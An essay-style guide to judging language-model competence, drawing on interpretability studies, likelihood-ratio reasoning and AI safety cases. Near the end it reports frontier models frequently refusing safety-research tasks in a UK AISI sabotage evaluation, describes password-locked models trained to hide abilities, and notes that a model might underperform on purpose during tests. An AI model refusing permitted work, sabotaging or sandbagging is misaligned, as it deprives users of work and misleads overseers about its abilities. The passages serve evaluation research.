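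Strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship games leave out a large share of the possible positions. Random games and random walks cover far more. The models trained on these random examples therefore had the best coverage, even though random practice alone would be a poor way to train a driver.

The championship version also shows the risk of reading too much into internal evidence. Beckmann and Queloz discuss maps of which squares influenced each version's moves. In the random-game version, only the squares that made the move legal mattered much. In the championship version, distant squares mattered too, and Beckmann and Queloz connect this with grasping the board as a system, which philosophers regard as a hallmark of understanding. But the championship version failed after a few unexpected moves. Its sensitivity to the whole board may reflect strategy, but it did not give the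 model a reliable grasp of the rules.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved all of the fully specified puzzles but scored only 21 percent on compression, which tests whether a model judges further statements the same way after two sets of clues that leave the same seatings open. A pair of clue sets failed if the model's verdicts differed on any of five statements, so some failures may be due to ordinary variation between answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

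### Changing what the model is trained to predict

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so ordinary training does little to make it summarise a journey as a current location. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training task that encourages such summaries. A small helper network receives the transformer's current internal state and the next token, and predicts the transformer's next internal state. If both this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are perfect, the current state must contain all the information from earlier tokens that is needed to predict later ones.

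On the Manhattan random walks, the new method scored 71 percent on compression, compared with 65 percent for ordinary training. With detours at 75 percent of turns, 95 percent of the new method's routes were valid, compared with 85 percent for ordinary training. The map drawn from the new method's routes still had errors, but they were few and mostly local.

The new objective explains only part of the improvement since 2024. Teoh and colleagues trained every model for six passes over the data, while the original study made only one. Their ordinary transformer already did better than the original random-walk model, which scored 50 and 74 percent. Another method, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, matched the new objective on detours but scored only 64 percent on compression. A compression score is therefore only a rough guide to how a model will handle detours, and an evaluator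 should measure both. The results show that transformers can avoid a badly incoherent map, but they are not evidence in favour of the models that had one.

### A bag of heuristics

A model can achieve high coverage without a single general rule. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on an internet forum in 2024, examined how the random-game version works out its internal board. One neuron implements roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person would state the rule for any line of discs, but this neuron handles only one. It also activates wrongly when B4 or C4 belongs to the wrong player, and later layers have to correct the result.

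Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. The game has 1,036 such arrangements. Neurons in three of the later layers, each tied to a single move, identified 75 percent of them almost perfectly. With a looser standard and a wider choice of neurons, the figure was 91 percent. Switching off one such neuron usually changed the probability of the move by only a percentage point or two, except in the last layer. Some neurons track how far the game has gone, which helps because edge squares are more often legal late in the game.

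The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT has only such local rules, though they could not rule out a general algorithm alongside them. Readers of the post suggested that this patchwork of rules may be close to the best this kind of network can do. When a transformer processes a new move, its early layers cannot use the board state that its late layers computed for the previous move, so it has to work out the position again from the list of moves. Applying many local rules at once may be an efficient way to do that.

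At least one game-playing network uses more than heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero internally represents good future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions.

A patchwork structure of this kind isn't enough to explain the incoherent maps and the failures under detours. The random-game version of Othello-GPT is also a patchwork, as far as anyone can tell, and it passes the compression, distinction and detour tests almost perfectly. An evaluator has to test a patchwork to find out whether it has gaps.

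### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that internal organisation matters even when there are no gaps. They compare two small networks that each draw a picture of a skull by taking the coordinates of each pixel and returning its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the underlying networks. The researchers trained the second, which had the same layout but random starting weights, to copy the first one's output by gradient descent, the standard training method. The two pictures look identical.

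Because each neuron also has a value for every pixel, the researchers could display its activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The copy's pictures were jumbled, and symmetry did not appear until the final layer. The researchers also changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the copy, such changes produced meaningless distortions.

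Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, here symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should vary independently interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity occurs once and independent features stay separate. They also looked for hidden order in the copy, for example in combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and found no sign of any.

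Each pixel of the skull is a separate input, so the copy gives the right answer on every input it could receive, at least as far as the eye can tell. Its internal disorder is therefore no evidence against the claim that it can draw this skull, though the disorder does matter for claims about what would happen after a change.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested one such claim. They took networks with equally good outputs and trained them further on only part of the input, alternating many times between a variation and the original. They then checked the networks on the rest of the input. In the simplest case, y = |x|, they trained only on positive values of x and changed the slope. Networks built by hand around the symmetry lost much less accuracy on negative values than networks trained from scratch. The Picbreeder networks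 had a similar advantage with images. But an update that breaks the symmetry, or changes the slope too much at once, also damages a unified network.

These experiments support a claim about small networks under further training, but it is much less clear that large language models are fractured in the same way. Each skull network had to learn only one picture, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls, which they had not tried, might lead a network to learn symmetry. They also leave open whether other architectures or training methods would avoid the problem.

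In a later study, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of the evolved skull network, reset its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. This time, partly organised and often symmetric features appeared. They also found more order after removing duplicate neurons, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. But the effect depended on which connections remained, and it was strongest at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture. Gradient descent can find orderly solutions to these tasks, though it usually didn't.

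*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models replaced people. The rerun produced a cruder skull, and the network that drew it was only partly organized. Most changes to a single weight left something that still looked like a skull, but none neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

Kumar and colleagues offer only thin evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three. This suggests that it used different methods for the two sums. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues say that GPT-4 may have acquired one unified method, or that its separate methods may cover more cases. Correct answers fit both explanations, so testing the hypothesis requires internal evidence from large models. A network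 that draws a skull can't provide that evidence.

### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz draw a more favourable conclusion from similar evidence. They divide understanding into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature connects many descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it represents how things are related and, in the best cases, tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces a long list of separate facts, and their main example is the small network that adds numbers by rotation. On this view, whether language models understand is too crude a question, because one model can reach different tiers on different tasks.

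A model can also use several mechanisms on the same task. When researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, they found two paths running in parallel. One path estimates the answer at about 92. The other works out the last digit, getting 5 from the 6 and the 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

Neither path could do the sum alone, and together they look nothing like the method children learn in school. Kumar and colleagues cite this circuit as a sign of fracture, while Beckmann and Queloz treat it as one of many cases in which parts work together to produce a correct answer. The circuit somewhat supports Beckmann and Queloz's reading, because its two paths do different jobs, whereas one method for pencils and another for chickens would both do the same job.

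An evaluator can use a circuit like this to predict errors. If the answer depended only on the estimate and the last digit, an estimate off by more than five would produce a sum wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85 or 105. Claude 3.5 has some protection against this, because part of the second path also works out the last two digits. If a model's wrong sums mostly differed from the right ones by exactly ten, that would suggest the protection sometimes fails.

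Mechanisms that run in parallel can interfere with each other. Beckmann and Queloz describe work on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that correctly processes logical form, along with others that respond to whether the content is plausible. The other circuits outweighed the formal one, so the models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being edible fruit.

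In another study, Jack Merullo and colleagues measured the mixture across whole models by separating weights that matter for many kinds of input from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts but left logical reasoning largely intact. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we cannot tell from good behaviour alone whether a model produced an answer through real understanding or a much simpler trick. They think we should therefore trust models less than we trust people, who also rely on shortcuts but can notice and override them.

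### When a patchwork is good enough

A model is competent at a task if its patchwork of rules covers the whole task. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games almost always picks a legal move, even after long runs of moves it would not have chosen. It would be an anthropocentric mistake to deny that it can play legal Othello because it lacks one elegant rule, since that rejects its method for being unlike ours. Whether it understands the game is a separate question.

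The shortest-route taxi model can give directions between two points in Manhattan to a driver who follows them exactly. A patchwork is good enough for that task, but not for navigating Manhattan, if navigating includes recovering from a wrong turn. Only the detour test revealed this limit.

A patchwork that covers the whole task still falls short if its parts conflict and the wrong one determines the answer, as in the syllogisms. An evaluator can test for this with cases in which the suspected shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. A claim that the model will keep its ability through further training needs separate evidence, since the skull networks gave the same answers before such training and different ones after it.

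Patchworks also make it harder to draw conclusions about untested cases. If researchers show that a network adds by rotation, they have a reason to expect correct answers for pairs of numbers that nobody has tried. A local rule about A4 gives them no reason to expect correct answers about H7. For Othello, an evaluator could in principle check all 1,036 arrangements. No complete list exists for questions in ordinary language, so an evaluator who finds a patchwork there can estimate a success rate on a stated kind of question but has little basis for a claim about every question.

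## Combine the two kinds of evidence

By this stage an evaluator may have a failure profile, a suspected cause and some results from inside the network. None of these alone shows whether the model is competent, because each fits more than one account of how the model works. To combine them, the evaluator writes down the rival accounts, estimates how probable each finding would be if a given account were true, and sees which account makes the findings most probable overall.

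### Four explanations of a failure

The model may have a general mechanism but fail because of something else. For example, it may be able to compare any two numbers but make mistakes with the answer format. The general mechanism can also produce errors itself. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, an open model from 2021, adds by a general method based on sines and cosines but still gets 19.5 percent of sums wrong, most often by exactly 10. The paper attributes these errors to neurons whose activity repeats every ten numbers, because they promote the right answer along with the numbers 10 above and 10 below it. The errors don't seem to be failures to carry, since the last digits were no more likely to add up to more than 10 in sums where the answer was 10 too low than in other sums.

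A second possibility is that the model has a general mechanism but doesn't use it on some inputs. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the reasoning models that developers make by training them further. They had a base model write solutions to maths problems. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they used the reasoning model's activations to decide what kind of step was due, such as checking a result. They then pushed the base model towards that step by adding one of 5 to 15 learned vectors.

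For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, this method closed about 76 percent of the gap between the two models, although the researchers intervened on only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. So few vectors could not contain the solutions. These base models probably already had the reasoning steps and mainly needed to learn when to use them. For models trained to imitate another model's written solutions, the method closed only 11 percent of the gap. Either the base models lacked those steps or the vectors failed to trigger them.

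Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. They raised Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy on a set of maths questions from 61.1 to 71.3 percent without changing its weights, by adding directions derived from a smaller Qwen model.

The remaining explanations are that the model uses a patchwork of partial rules or that it has memorised answers. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation when a model does worse after only the numbers in a problem change. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as critics of Apple's GSM-Symbolic study pointed out, so the evaluator has to keep the difficulty the same.

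"It is only predicting the next word" does not belong on this list, because it is true of a language model under all four explanations and so gives no reason to expect one test result over another. Grzankowski and colleagues require an explanation that is supposed to debunk an ability to be incompatible with that ability and to be the better explanation. Appeals to next-word prediction usually fail the first requirement, since a model may have learned to reason in order to predict text about reasoning.

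More than one of the four can be true of the same model, and even of the same answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". But a shortcut to "Austin" also ran in parallel with this two-step route. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task rather than what kind of system the model is.

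### What each explanation predicts

| Test | General mechanism, auxiliary factor | General mechanism, not engaged | Patchwork | Memorised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Little effect, unless it changes the auxiliary factor | Some wordings restore success | Failures where a cue is missing or misleading | Sharp drop, even after small changes |
| Rising difficulty | Decline as the constraint tightens | Little effect while the mechanism is in use | Drops where the rules run out or conflict | Familiarity matters more than difficulty |
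| Removing the constraint | Most failures disappear | Little effect, unless it also triggers the mechanism | Few failures disappear | Little effect |
| Causal intervention | Answers change as predicted | Triggering the mechanism repairs failures | Answers change as predicted where a rule applies | Edits do not produce correct answers to new problems |
| Coverage tests | Passes once the constraint is gone | Passes while the mechanism is in use | Clusters of failures, unless the rules cover the whole task | Fails on most unfamiliar cases |

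Causal interventions separate a general mechanism from a patchwork less well than one might expect. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A general method would put both lengths on the same scale and compare them. In logarithms to base 10, the difference is

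log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ −0.04,

where 0.01 and 1 are the sizes of the two units in metres. The result is negative, so 1.2 m is longer, and it is close to zero, so the comparison is a close one.

The models were accurate when the difference was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. An imprecise general method would also struggle with close pairs, so this pattern doesn't decide the matter. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tried to predict which length a model would prefer. For one Qwen model and metric lengths, two crude cues (which numeral is larger and which unit is larger) accounted for 76 percent of the variation in its preferences on close pairs, while the true difference accounted for 2 percent. The 2 percent figure is low partly because the true difference hardly varies among close pairs, but a model that converted the units properly shouldn't follow the cues.

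When the researchers altered the activations aligned with the differences in numeral and in unit, the model's answers shifted as predicted. But the correct calculation also uses those two differences, so a model that used the general method should pass the same test. Someone who had done only the intervention could easily have concluded that this model uses the general method, when it probably doesn't.

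Reuse across tasks is better evidence of a general mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. They include all but one of the neurons that matter for calculations with cyclic quantities such as hours, and they remain important when the questions are reworded. The model still got 86 percent of additions right when all the layer's other neurons of this type were switched off, compared with 95 percent normally. Most errors involved larger numbers, and the paper suggests that its list may omit some neurons needed for those. An evaluator should not treat errors caused by an incomplete description of a mechanism as evidence that the mechanism itself is incomplete.

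### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another. For a general mechanism and a patchwork with gaps, it is

ratio = probability of the finding if the mechanism is general / probability of the finding if it is a patchwork.

The evaluator starts with odds that reflect their prior beliefs and multiplies them by the ratio for each finding. The numbers below are invented, and the starting odds are even.

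| Finding | Probability if general | Probability if patchwork | Ratio | Odds, general to patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on a randomly chosen item | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1/6 | 1:6 |
| Passed causal test | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1:4 |
| Passed coverage test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 2:1 |

One failure shifts the odds heavily towards the patchwork. Passing the causal test barely shifts them back, since a patchwork would often pass it too. The coverage test accounts for most of the shift back, leaving the evaluator with odds of 2 to 1 that the mechanism is general, or a probability of about 67 percent.

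The result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the general mechanism were as error-prone as GPT-J's, it would fail on a random item with probability 0.195 instead of 0.05, and the final odds would be almost 8:1. If a patchwork had a 0.3 chance of passing the coverage test instead of 0.1, the odds would be 2:3, making the patchwork more likely. The evaluator should therefore estimate these probabilities, where possible, from systems whose workings are known, and report how much the odds change when the estimates do.

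A coverage test cannot distinguish a general mechanism from a patchwork with hardly any gaps, which the random-game version of Othello-GPT seems to have. An evaluator doesn't need that distinction to make a claim about how often the model succeeds on cases like those tested.

### Failures that someone went looking for

The failure in the example came from a randomly chosen item. Suppose instead that someone tried 1,000 items and posted one wrong answer online. If the model fails 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent items is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 1, and if it fails 30 percent of the time, the chance is even closer to 1. The ratio of the two chances is therefore also almost exactly 1, so the posted failure leaves the odds effectively unchanged. With the same causal and coverage results as before, the odds would end at 12:1 instead of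 2:1.

The number of failures would still have been informative. A general mechanism with these error rates should fail on about 50 of the 1,000 items, and the patchwork on about 300. Finding only one failure among all 1,000 would be overwhelming evidence for the general mechanism over this patchwork, although a reader who sees just the wrong answer will probably conclude the opposite. A searcher who stops at the first failure would test 20 items on average with the general mechanism and about three with the patchwork.

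However hard someone looked for it, a failure still refutes a worst-case claim.

### Circuits chosen from many

Researchers who look inside networks also search for examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample and rightly treat them as existence proofs. The Dallas example shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps, but not how often.

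The arithmetic is the same as for failures. Suppose a researcher finds a tidy circuit on 60 percent of prompts if the mechanism is general and on 20 percent if it is a patchwork. Finding a tidy circuit on one randomly chosen prompt then triples the odds that the mechanism is general. But a researcher who tries 20 prompts and publishes only the best circuit will almost certainly have a tidy one either way. The probability is nearly 1 if the mechanism is general and 0.99 if it is a patchwork. Reporting all 20 attempts would help, though an attempt may fail because of the tool and not the model.

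Some circuits and features that researchers report do not exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 positive results even when there is nothing to find. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. Some of the model's internal patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

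Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest cases. For the others, the paper recommends comparison with a network with random weights, the baseline also used for probes. A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, and more data of the same kind won't change it. The evaluator has to find an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

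Researchers can also reduce this problem by using one set of data to choose what to test and another to test it. Lindsey and colleagues finalized the labels of their features before measuring the effects of changing those features. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained a probe at every layer of a model to read the size of a number, picked the best probe on one set of examples and reported its accuracy on another.

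### When findings are not independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, under each hypothesis, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the next. This assumption is often false. The causal and coverage tests may use the same easy items or the same prompt template, or both may rely on one faulty probe. In the worked example, if every model that passed the coverage test were certain to pass the causal test, the causal result would add no evidence, and the odds would be 4:3 instead of 2:1. To correct for this, one can estimate the probability of each result given the results already counted, or count closely related tests as one.

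Repeating the same prompt is the most extreme case. If someone ran one prompt three times without randomness and counted three independent failures, they would move the odds from even to 1:216, when the evidence supports only 1:6.

Evaluators can make a similar mistake when they explain a failure. They notice an error, think of a mechanism that would produce it, and then count the error as evidence for the mechanism, using it twice. To support the mechanism, they need to test something else it predicts.

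### Why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.8

Internal evidence can sometimes explain a failure instead of just being weighed against it, and the explanation need not favour the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) examined a model trained on artificial school maths problems. Probes could detect some of its mistakes before it wrote the first step, because its activations already wrongly marked a quantity as necessary or as ready to calculate. These errors arose while the model was working out what to do, so they were not slips in writing the answer.

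The best-known explanation of this kind reflects better on the model. In October 2024, Kevin Meng and colleagues at the research lab Transluce released *Monitor*, a tool that finds the neurons behind a model's answer and describes them in words. They used it on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The tool found neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. Both associations favour the wrong answer, because 9/11 comes after 9/8 in a calendar and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 in the Bible. When Meng and colleagues switched such neurons off, the model got the comparison right.

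We would expect this result if an irrelevant association were interfering, and switching neurons off seems unlikely to give a model a new method for comparing decimals. But the question has only two possible answers, so any disturbance that changes a wrong answer is likely to make it right. A fair test needs many comparisons, including some that the model already gets right, and a control in which the researcher switches off random neurons.

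The labels are also less certain than the effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and found many that were wrong or incomplete. One neuron described as responding to small or minor changes was also highly active for words with the opposite meaning. More often, neurons responded to an unrelated but coherent concept. For example, a "Bible verse" neuron might respond to many other pairs of numbers separated by a mark.

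There are at least two rival explanations. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* blames tokenisation, because a model that receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11" may compare the 11 with the last token of the other number. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) argues that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value. When Llama 3 8B compared whole numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong 8 percent of the time if the hundreds digit differed and 6 percent if the units digit did. If it had represented the numbers by value, the pairs that differed in the hundreds digit should have been much easier, because their values are further apart.

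Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same comparison in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The error depended on the prompt's layout. The model always chose 9.11 with one layout and always chose 9.8 with another. Sandoval then took the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, from a correct run and inserted it into a failing one. This corrected the answer only at layer 10. Inserting output from a failing run into a correct one caused the error.

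Sandoval's results on four other pairs are the most useful for choosing between explanations. In both layouts, the model was right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. If it simply compared the tokens after the decimal point, it should have got all three wrong. Calendar order also predicts errors on the 8.12 and 3.25 pairs. September 11 is much better known than August 12, so fame might explain why the model failed on 9.11 but not on 8.12, but it also failed on 10.9 and 10.11. None of the simple explanations fits all five pairs.

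The repair did not work on 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval writes that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears, but the error appeared in only two of the five pairs, and the repair fixed one of them. The failure may not count for much, since the model's answer to that pair was unclear even in the good layout and there may have been no correct comparison to copy. The success may overstate what the repair can do, because the inserted activations came from a run on the same question and may have carried over the answer rather than a working method.

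Other details call for caution. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the model always picked its highest-scoring token, so these were repeats of one observation. According to the main text, a question-and-answer layout always fails, but an appendix lists that layout as the one that always works. Sandoval also found that any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough for the repair and that odd-numbered heads never helped. That would be strange, because a head's number has no bearing on what it computes.

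The dependence on layout is good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B can rank 9.8 above 9.11 and that something about the prompt prevents it from doing so. But five pairs are far too few to show that it has a general method for comparing decimals, and a patchwork of narrower rules that are sensitive to layout would explain the results about as well.

### The possible verdicts

If the evidence supports the claim as stated, the model counts as competent even without a general mechanism, as with Othello-GPT.

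More often the verdict will be "competent within these limits", and the limits are then part of the claim. For example, Sasaki and colleagues' models can compare lengths that are far apart, but they can't reliably compare lengths that are close. Limits on tools, prompt layout or answer length also belong in the verdict.

When a model has a mechanism but rarely uses it without help, the evaluator should call the capability latent. Many of the base models that Venhoff and colleagues studied are like this. A user who relies on such a model will be disappointed, but someone who knows how to trigger the mechanism may get much better results.

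It is right to judge a model not competent at a task when its failures are common on ordinary cases, persist after the evaluator has removed the plausible constraints, and reflect missing or conflicting rules. By these criteria, the taxi models trained on short routes are not competent at recovering from detours.

The evaluator should return "undetermined" if the odds are near even, or if a reasonable change in one of the assumed probabilities would reverse them. The worked example, at 2:1, is undetermined. The case that Yuchi and colleagues studied is too. They asked seven small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Probes recovered the right answer from the activations 93 to 99 percent of the time, but the models gave it only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Two of the models nearly always named the second number.

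Further training on such questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57 to 92 percent. The training may have connected an existing comparison to the output, or it may have taught the models to make one. Yuchi and colleagues did not edit the representation while the models were answering, so we can't tell which. The obvious next experiment would be to do this in the models from before this training, on pairs where the probe and the answer disagree.

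## Apply the result in a safety case

Suppose a software company tests a model on 400 pieces of code, each with a known security hole, and the model finds 12 of the holes, but a probe on its activations can tell this code from secure code 95 percent of the time. The company wants to claim that attackers can't use the model to find security holes. The 388 misses are weak support for that claim, since a better prompt or some further training might turn many of them into successes, and the probe's accuracy is a reason to worry that this would happen. The company also wants its programmers to rely on the model to check code before release. The 388 misses are enough to show that they shouldn't, and the probe's accuracy doesn't change that unless the company builds the probe into the product.

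The first claim calls for an inability argument, which is an argument that a model cannot do the harmful thing even when testers try hard to draw the ability out. The second calls for a reliability argument, which is an argument that a model will behave as it should in all but a tolerable number of cases. Either can form part of a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They expect developers to rely on inability arguments at first. As models become more capable, they expect developers to need other arguments, including that a model able to cause a catastrophe can be trusted not to.

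The developer has the burden of proof both when arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability and when arguing that it has a useful one. Evidence that leaves the model's competence undetermined is not enough for either argument.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation hard to match. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. During research, the main protection is containing the model in a sandbox, which is closed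 off from outside systems. Once staff use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the company also has to guard against large-scale misuse.

Reviewing a model again at each stage makes sense because the same evidence supports weaker conclusions as more people use the model. A few hundred failed attempts may be enough to support an inability argument when only 50 researchers can use the model. After release, millions of people can try prompts the researchers never thought of, and a failure rate that nobody noticed in the laboratory may produce failures every day.

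### Arguing that a model cannot do it

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Arthur Goemans and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer first lists risk models, which are specific ways the AI could lead to serious harm, such as helping an unskilled person break into a power company. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks that someone would have to manage to cause that harm, and decides how to test the AI on them, including which tools and how many attempts to allow. The test results support the claim about the proxy tasks, which supports the claim about the risk model, which supports the claim about the whole system.

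Breaking the argument up like this makes it easier to see where it might fail. For example, Mythos Preview failed in an attack on simulated industrial machinery, but it got stuck before it reached the machines, so the failure would have been weak evidence that it could not attack such machinery.

Failing a proxy task shows that a model cannot do it only if the elicitation was good enough, and internal structure can be a sign that it wasn't. In the study by Venhoff and colleagues, base models solved far more maths problems once the researchers triggered reasoning steps that the models already had. If an evaluator finds similar structure for a dangerous task, the model's failures should count for less until someone has tried to trigger it. If intervening on that structure produces correct answers, anyone with access to the weights can feasibly elicit the ability, and the safety case cannot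 claim otherwise. Finding no such structure is only mildly reassuring, since a probe can easily miss information stored in an unfamiliar form.

How hard an evaluator has to try is partly an experimental question. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Anyone testing such a model without the password would have thought it incapable. The researchers then tried different methods of recovering the hidden ability. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could measure how much of that ability each method recovered.

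Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, often recovered the full ability with only a few high-quality demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one kind of task also unlocked others, sometimes even those hidden behind a different password. A few examples could hardly have taught the models these skills from nothing, and certainly not skills the examples didn't cover, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities the models already had. In the number comparisons that Yuchi and colleagues studied, by contrast, further training might have taught the skill itself.

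When Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations and could only score the models' answers, reinforcement learning still often recovered the ability. But it works by rewarding successes, so it has little to reinforce if the model almost never succeeds. They conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which human testers may be unable to write if the model's hidden ability exceeds their own. Their locks may also have been unusually easy to remove, because the researchers installed them with the same kind of training that later removed them. A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, in which case its failures would not be evidence that it lacks the ability.

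A developer who wants to argue that a model can't do a task should therefore report results after fine-tuning as well as after prompting. If the model still fails after training on good demonstrations, the argument is much stronger, though it doesn't rule out that someone with more data or computing power could get the model to succeed.

Developers have already had to admit they could not make this argument. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained why it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier model. It had not determined that the model could substantially help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model's knowledge and skills in this area had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every previous model.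 In one small trial, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

Anthropic's decision depended on whether the inability argument still held, and the model helped enough in the trial to undermine it. The trial scored written plans and left out the laboratory work, so a good score was still far from a working weapon. A sceptic could reasonably say that the trial did not prove a dangerous ability, and Anthropic would have agreed.

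OpenAI reported a similar situation in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Waiting for conclusive evidence would therefore mean continuing to develop a model without safeguards that it might already need.

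### Arguing that a model will not fail

A reliability argument needs many more tests. By the 3/n rule, a model that passes 3,000 out of 3,000 independent tests may still fail up to 0.1 percent of the time, which would be up to 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To lower that bound to ten failures, the developer would need the model to pass three million tests without failing any.

If the model fails just one of the 3,000 tests, the upper bound rises to about 16,000 failures in ten million uses, which is not very different from before. But there is now also a lower bound. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is at least 0.0017 percent, or about 170 failures in ten million uses. That rate is acceptable if a failure means a badly worded email. If a failure means that the model deletes a hospital's records, the single failure is enough to reject the safety case, even if an orderly mechanism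 produced the other 2,999 answers.

Blaming a failure on an auxiliary factor does little to help a safety case. If a model deletes a hospital's records because its context got too long, it may still be competent at managing records, but the hospital has lost them. Knowing the cause is useful mainly because it may suggest a repair, and the repaired system then needs its own tests.

The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no instance of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with safety-relevant research tasks. A refusal may be a problem in its own right, but it doesn't show what the model would have done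 had it accepted the work. Counting refusals as clean trials would therefore make n too large and the bound too low.

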